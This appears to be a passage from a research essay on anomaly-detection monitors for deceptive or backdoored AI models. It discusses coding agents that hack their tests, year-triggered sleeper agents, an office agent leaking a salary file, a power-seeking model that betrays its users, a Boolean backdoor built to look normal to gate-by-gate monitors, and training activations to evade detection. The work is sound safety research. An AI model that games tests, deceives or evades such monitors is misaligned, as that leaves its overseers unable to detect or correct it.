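A coding agent may cheat so often that cheating is part of its ordinary behaviour. If an operator built a trusted set from the recent output of the GPT-OSS copy that learned to hack its tests, they would be treating exploits as normal.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the signal disappears. Suppose that honest answers and hacks each vary with a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and that their averages are 6 apart. The table gives the distance of an average hack and an average honest answer from the mean of the trusted set, in standard deviations of that set:

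| Share of hacks in the trusted set | Average hack | Average honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

When hacks make up 60% of the data, the honest answers look more anomalous than the hacks. Christiano's more ambitious method would also fail here, because it assumes that bad reasons account for only a small share of the data.

The operator can take the trusted set from somewhere else, such as an earlier version of the model or solutions that people have checked. However, using an earlier version also makes harmless effects of the later training look unusual. If hacks are that common, it may be better to train a probe instead of using anomaly detection, since reviewers can quickly collect enough hacks to train one.

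### A trusted set that already contains the behaviour

Contamination can also be rare and accidental. For example, a coding model might insert security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Ten of 10,000 prompts might happen to give that year, and reviewers might overlook the holes in the model's answers.

Ten bad examples do little harm to some detectors. With the numbers in the table, the average hack would still be 5.9 standard deviations from the mean. Functional attribution also tolerates some contamination, but the weight-direction monitor is much more sensitive to it.

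Christiano's ε is meant to deal with this problem by allowing for a small share of bad reasons. It also causes more false alarms, because the detector will flag harmless reasons rarer than ε. In Christiano's extreme example, a billion equally common harmless reasons explain the data and ε is one in a billion, so the detector can't distinguish any one of them from tampering.

Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to collect a set of examples that is both varied enough to cover normal use and free of misbehaviour. A deceptive model might already be committing small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training. Careful review can't fully solve this, but an operator can at least draw examples from several sources, so that one model's hidden habit doesn't appear in all of them.

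### Harm that comes from ordinary processing

When an office agent emails a salary file to an outsider, its internal processing may be as normal as when it emails a file to a colleague. The harm lies in who receives the file, so a rule that blocks confidential attachments to outside addresses would be a better safeguard than an anomaly score.

Deception could pose a more serious version of the same problem. Matolcsi describes a model that always does whatever will best help it gain power in the long run. During training, that means behaving well. When it later betrays its users, it does so for the same reason it behaved well in training.

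Christiano answered a similar objection in the comments on the 2022 post. Suppose the model always decides whether to tell the truth or betray its users, and in training it always chooses the truth. An explanation that replaces this decision with a fixed "tell the truth" still accounts for everything the model did in training. That explanation fails as soon as the model decides to lie, so the detector would raise an alarm. This is a good answer in principle, but it requires someone to find the decision inside the network.

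An example that Thomas Read found, published by Christiano and colleagues, shows how normal each part of a backdoor can look. The original function gives 1 only if the last two bits, x₃ and x₄, are both 1. The backdoored version, for four bits, is

f* = ((x₁ or x₄x₂)x₂ or x₄x₃)x₃

where writing two terms side by side means "and". The two functions differ only on the input 1110. The same construction works for any number of bits, so the trigger can be one input in billions. Yet every "and" and "or" in the formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a monitor that checked them one by one would find nothing unusual. If someone multiplies out the formula, a separate term x₁x₂x₃ appears, which in the longer versions is almost never true. A defender might therefore succeed by first rewriting the computation, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent for a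 language model.

Christiano is more optimistic that a distinction exists. One test for prime numbers checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, and so do a few other numbers, such as 561, for a different reason. Efficient algorithms can tell the two groups apart, and in 2022 Christiano knew of no clear case of two distinct mechanisms that efficient algorithms could not tell apart. But Christiano also noted that an efficient algorithm for this can exist and still be very hard to find.

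People can also deliberately train models so that their activations look ordinary to such monitors. Keenan et al. and Haselhorst et al. both reported in 2026 that their detectors resisted this in limited tests.

### Are planted backdoors a fair test?

Nearly all the evidence on sleeper agents comes from backdoors that researchers planted. Christiano recommends these backdoors as a test because a backdoored model has two clearly different mechanisms, and it is easy to check whether a detector can distinguish them. A general method for detecting a change of mechanism should pass this test. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also describes deliberately trained deception as informative, but predicts that deception emerging in real use will be more varied and far harder to detect.

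Planted backdoors may be easier to detect than deception that develops on its own. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model on a sharp contrast, such as 2023 against 2024, creates a convenient boundary in its activations, and that gradually developing deception would probably lack one. Anthropic raised a similar doubt about its own probes. This is plausible, but nobody has a naturally deceptive model to test it on.

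Another objection is that a backdoored model may not be deceiving anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that fine-tuning shapes what a model does rather than what it believes, so it may instil a reflex instead of a strategy. Testing a detector on such a model could mislead researchers in either direction. For example, a detector that looks for signs of planning might fail on a reflex but still work on a model that schemes.

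In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) looked for artificial traces in *model organisms*, which are models that researchers have deliberately given some behaviour to study it. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's on 10,000 ordinary web passages, translated the difference into words, and had a language model judge whether the words were related to the planted behaviour. In some models they were, even though the researchers had chosen the passages without regard to that behaviour. Such traces would give an unfair advantage to detectors that compare a suspect model with its original.

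But careless training can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang and colleagues tested the *logit lens*, a common tool that translates activations from the middle of the network directly into words, on 19 models with harmless planted quirks. It worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). So planted behaviours don't always make a detector look better than it is, although these quirks were not sleeper agents and the study did not test distance-based monitors.

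Researchers can partly avoid the problem by testing on behaviour they didn't plant. Haselhorst and colleagues did this with political censorship, and the signal was weaker than on their planted backdoors. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on 90 politically sensitive questions put to models developed in China. Censorship may differ from scheming as much as a planted backdoor does, but nobody designed it as a test case.
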